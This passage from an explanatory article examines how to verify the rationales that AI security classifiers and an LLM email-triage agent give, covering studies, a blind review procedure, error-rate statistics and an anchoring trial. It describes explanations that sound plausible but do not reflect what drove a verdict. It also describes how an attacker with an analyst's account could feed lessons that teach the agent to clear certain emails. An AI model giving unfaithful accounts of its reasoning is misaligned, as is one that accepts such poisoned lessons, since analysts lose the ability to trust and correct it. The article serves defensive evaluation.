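The results are also somewhat circular, because FINER weights its explanations by the same measure that He and colleagues use to grade them. The extra training also relies on explanations that nobody has checked. If the highlighted code is an artifact, one copy trains the classifier to treat malware without the artifact as benign, which could strengthen the shortcut a developer wants to remove. The copies made from false alarms may counteract this, but He and colleagues don't show how often they do.

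A separate, more convincing test used 13 files from three malware samples, in which experts had labelled the malicious functions. FINER ranked those functions higher than a competing tool did in 11 of the 13 files. This test checks the explanations against what the programs do, but does not show what the classifier relied on. Five experienced analysts preferred FINER's explanations to the other tool's in every case and rated them 4 out of 5 on average. They also wanted to see how the highlighted functions were connected.

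### Other recent tests

More recent security papers use different kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024), a study of vulnerability detectors, separately measures whether an explanation describes the detector and whether it points to the lines of code that cause or fix the vulnerability.

*PROVEX* (2025) is less careful. It explains alerts about attacks on computer systems and, in a case study, highlights a web server that starts a new process. The match with the known attack, feedback from peers and the researchers' own analysis suggest that the explanation would help an investigator, but they don't show that it describes the detector. *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) scores written explanations by their similarity to other text, but a sentence could be similar and still be false because of a single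 wrong word.

*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) describes a model that produces its verdict and explanation together. The paper tests it on five security tasks and measures fidelity, sparsity, stability and speed. *EGAMA-RC* (2026) uses the stability of an explanation to decide how to handle a malware sample, and explicitly doesn't treat SHAP as proof of malicious causality. Sending unstable cases to an analyst seems sensible, but a stable explanation can still be wrong every time.

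### A review procedure

The procedure below is a synthesis of these ideas. It isn't an established protocol, and none of these studies tested it as a whole.

1. Someone draws a random sample from all the classifier's verdicts, including the items it called benign.
2. An analyst investigates each item without seeing the verdict or the explanation, labels it malicious, benign or undecided, and records the evidence.
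3. The analyst then sees the explanation, divided into separate claims. For each claim, they answer two questions: is it true of this item, and if so, is it evidence of malice, evidence of harmlessness, or neither?
4. Separately, a developer compares each claim with the input that the classifier received, alters the cited features, and queries the classifier again.

Analysts can test the true label in step 2 and the true behaviour in step 3. Only step 4 tests the model's basis.

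*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) has a good example for step 4. A harmful script contains variables with names such as "harmful_item". If a developer changes only these names, the script still does the same thing, so a large fall in the score would show that the detector relied on them, even if the explanation cited the harmful code.

The developer should also alter features that the explanation doesn't cite, for comparison, because almost any change may move the score a little. Realistic replacements are better than blanks, since a strange input can lower the score by itself. For a language model, the developer should also submit the original item several times to learn how much the output varies when the input stays the same.

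For Sajad's sign-in alert, the analyst would label the email benign. They would mark the claim about urgency as true but weak evidence, because genuine security alerts are also urgent. They would mark the claim about capturing sensitive information as false. A developer could then replace "immediately" in one copy of the email and "your" in another. If only replacing "your" lowered the phishing score, the rationale would have emphasised "immediately" even though replacing it didn't lower the score, and left out a word that did affect it.

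### From the results to a repair

| Analyst's finding | Test on the model | Likely fault | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is true and supports the verdict | Score changes | None found | Nothing |
| Claim is true and supports the verdict | Score doesn't change | Explanation is plausible but not faithful | Explainer |
| Claim is true but isn't evidence for the verdict | Score changes | Model may rely on an artifact | Training data |
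| Claim is true but isn't evidence for the verdict | Score doesn't change | Explanation cites something irrelevant | Explainer |
| Claim is false, but the classifier's input contains it | Score changes | System misread the item | Feature extraction |
| Claim is false, and the input doesn't contain it | Nothing to alter | Explainer invented it | Explainer |
| Fact is true, but the conclusion goes too far | Either result | Overstatement | Wording |

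Feature extraction can cause a false claim. APOLLO looks up only the first web address in an email, so a scan could find "the link" harmless while a second link leads to a phishing site. Retraining the language model wouldn't fix that. The phrase "typosquat-shaped" in the FastAPI record needed rewording, but that wouldn't have corrected the verdict.

If the score doesn't change, the classifier may have a second feature that serves the same purpose, as the VPN classifier did, so the developer should also alter related features together. Before removing a surprising feature, the developer should check that it changes the score on many items. The first row doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, since every claim about Hopper's component was true but the component was harmless.

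### Twelve false rationales in 200

Suppose analysts review 200 randomly chosen rationales and find that 12 contain at least one false claim about the item. The estimated rate is 12/200, or 6%. Because another sample would give a somewhat different number, the result needs a margin of error. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small percentages:

[ p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ] / (1 + z²/n).

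Here p is 0.06, n is 200, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives (0.0696 ± 0.0343) / 1.0192, or about 3.5% to 10.2%, so the true rate could be 4% or 9%. With 800 reviews and the same percentage, the interval would shrink to about 4.6% to 7.9%. Even if the analysts found no false rationales in 200 reviews, the upper end would be about 1.9%.

This 6% is the rate of false statements about the items. It doesn't include rationales that are true but unfaithful, which have to be counted separately using the tests in step 4.

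The calculation also depends on a random sample. Suppose a system handles 10,000 emails, flags 2,000 and clears 8,000. If 2% of the rationales for flagged emails and 7% of those for cleared emails are false, there are 40 + 560 = 600 false rationales, or 6% overall. A team that reviews only flagged emails will estimate 2%. Reviewing all 2,000 would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be a third of the true rate.

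Microsoft's agent makes this bias likely because it closes the alerts it considers false alarms. cristinadagamah says false alarms make up more than 90% of reported emails in most organisations. Comments on changed verdicts are an even worse sample, since they come only from cases where an analyst already thought the agent was wrong.

A team that wants to learn about both flagged and cleared emails can review 100 from each group and weight the results by the group's share of the total. If 20% of the emails were flagged, and the reviewers found two false rationales among the flagged emails and seven among the cleared ones, the estimated overall rate of false rationales would be 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 7% = 6%.

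### Why the analyst should label first

Bono's trial shows how much a verdict and rationale can influence a professional. He changed the agent's verdict on some malicious emails to "not malicious" and attached reasons taken from genuine emails of a similar kind. He also changed some correct verdicts on benign emails to "malicious".

| Agent's verdict | Measure | With verdict and rationale | Without them |
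|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Analyst agreed | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Analyst agreed | 86% | 65% |
| False "malicious" | Analyst missed the error | 54% | 48% |
| False "not malicious" | Analyst missed the error | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's false reassurance missed 46% of those malicious emails, compared with 17% for analysts without the agent. This is anchoring, in which people's judgements shift towards an answer they have already seen. The trial can't show how much of the effect came from the agent's rationale, because the rationale was in a separate text file that analysts may not have opened.

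Deferring to the agent was fairly reasonable for the task. Bono told these analysts that 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct, and agreeing with those verdicts prevented many false alarms. But checking the agent requires independent judgment, which an analyst who defers to it can't provide.

Bono concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails that the agent has cleared, because they will probably agree with it. But analysts without the agent caught 83% of the same malicious emails, so his results give at least as much support to sending analysts a random sample of cleared emails with the agent's verdicts hidden.

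Interface design may also help. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports that novices trusted written rationales too much, and that tools for changing an input and watching the result reduced passive reliance. It still recommends written rationales as the main explanation for junior analysts, followed by the interactive view. A review should instead start with the interactive view and show the written rationale second.

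### When analysts disagree

A blind label can be wrong as well. In the trial, analysts without the agent called about 35% of the ordinary benign emails malicious. At that rate, an analyst labeling a sample of 200 emails, 24 of them malicious, would get about 62 of the 176 benign ones wrong. The payment scheme probably encouraged this, because analysts earned four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and only one point for a benign email. Bono took the correct answers from a more thorough analysis by expert graders and security researchers.

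Two analysts should review each item separately, and a third should investigate their disagreements. The third should also investigate some of the items they agree on, because both may have made the same mistake.

Percent agreement between reviewers can be misleading when most rationales are true. If two reviewers each marked 6% of rationales false at random, without reading any, they would agree on about 89% of them (0.94² + 0.06²). Reporting the disputed cases is more useful. If both reviewers reject 8 rationales out of 200 and still disagree on another 8, the estimated share of false rationales is between 4% and 8%, before sampling error.

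Analysts should also be able to answer "can't tell". If they can't check a claim that a domain belongs to an attacker, forcing them to choose true or false hides the lack of evidence.

### Mistaken and hostile feedback

Feedback that changes a model needs more protection than feedback that only measures it. Microsoft's agent checks new comments for conflicts with old ones. If the old comment is the mistaken one, the correct new comment triggers a conflict, and to teach the agent, the analyst has to either reword the new comment or get someone with the Security Administrator role to reject the earlier lesson. Administrators can reject lessons only one at a time, so removing many bad ones would be slow.

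A sensible comment can also become a bad rule. In another of Microsoft's examples, the comment is that file-sharing emails should come only from Contoso.com, a fictional provider. Such emails from other senders are therefore suspicious, but those from Contoso aren't necessarily safe. A lesson that treated them all as safe would help an attacker who had taken over a Contoso account. The analyst may notice such an error in the preview.

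*Talking Back* (2025) describes a system called Frank that asks users to reconsider when they label similar examples differently. The paper suggests letting users answer with a reason that distinguishes the two. For a security team, this could help separate mistakes from real differences, as when one of two similar invoices comes from a real supplier and the other from an impostor. This method wouldn't stop someone who lies consistently.

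An attacker with access to an analyst's account could teach a system to clear certain emails. FINER leaves attacks outside its design and assumes that inputs and models are benign. A safer process would require a second person's approval for each lesson, test the lesson on emails with known labels, including recent attacks, and allow it to be undone. Access to the results of step 4 should also be limited, because an attacker could use a list of the features that lower a malware score to decide what to change.

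### What a review costs

Analysts in the Microsoft trial spent about two minutes on each email. (The paper's table gives the times in seconds, but they make sense only if they are minutes.) At that speed, one analyst needs nearly seven hours to label 200 emails. If two analysts each label all 200, the total is more than 13 hours. Neither figure includes the time needed to check claims.

Malware takes much longer. He and colleagues gave their five analysts programs with 71 functions on average. Each program would take about 26 minutes, so one analyst would need about 87 hours for 200 of them. He and colleagues also cite an estimate of 92 minutes to reverse-engineer one sample, which would bring the total to about 307 hours.

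Tests on the model take less staff time, because software can make most of the changes and submit the altered copies. If each rationale has five claims and each claim needs five altered versions, 200 items require 5,000 queries, plus those for the comparisons with uncited features. It is hard to make realistic changes that preserve the program's behaviour, and doing so for compiled malware may take an expert.

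A team with little time could review 50 randomly chosen items every month and test the model more thoroughly only when a problem recurs. Three false rationales in the first 50 would again give a rate of 6%, but the interval would be about 2% to 16%, so the team would need several months of results to tell whether a repair had worked.
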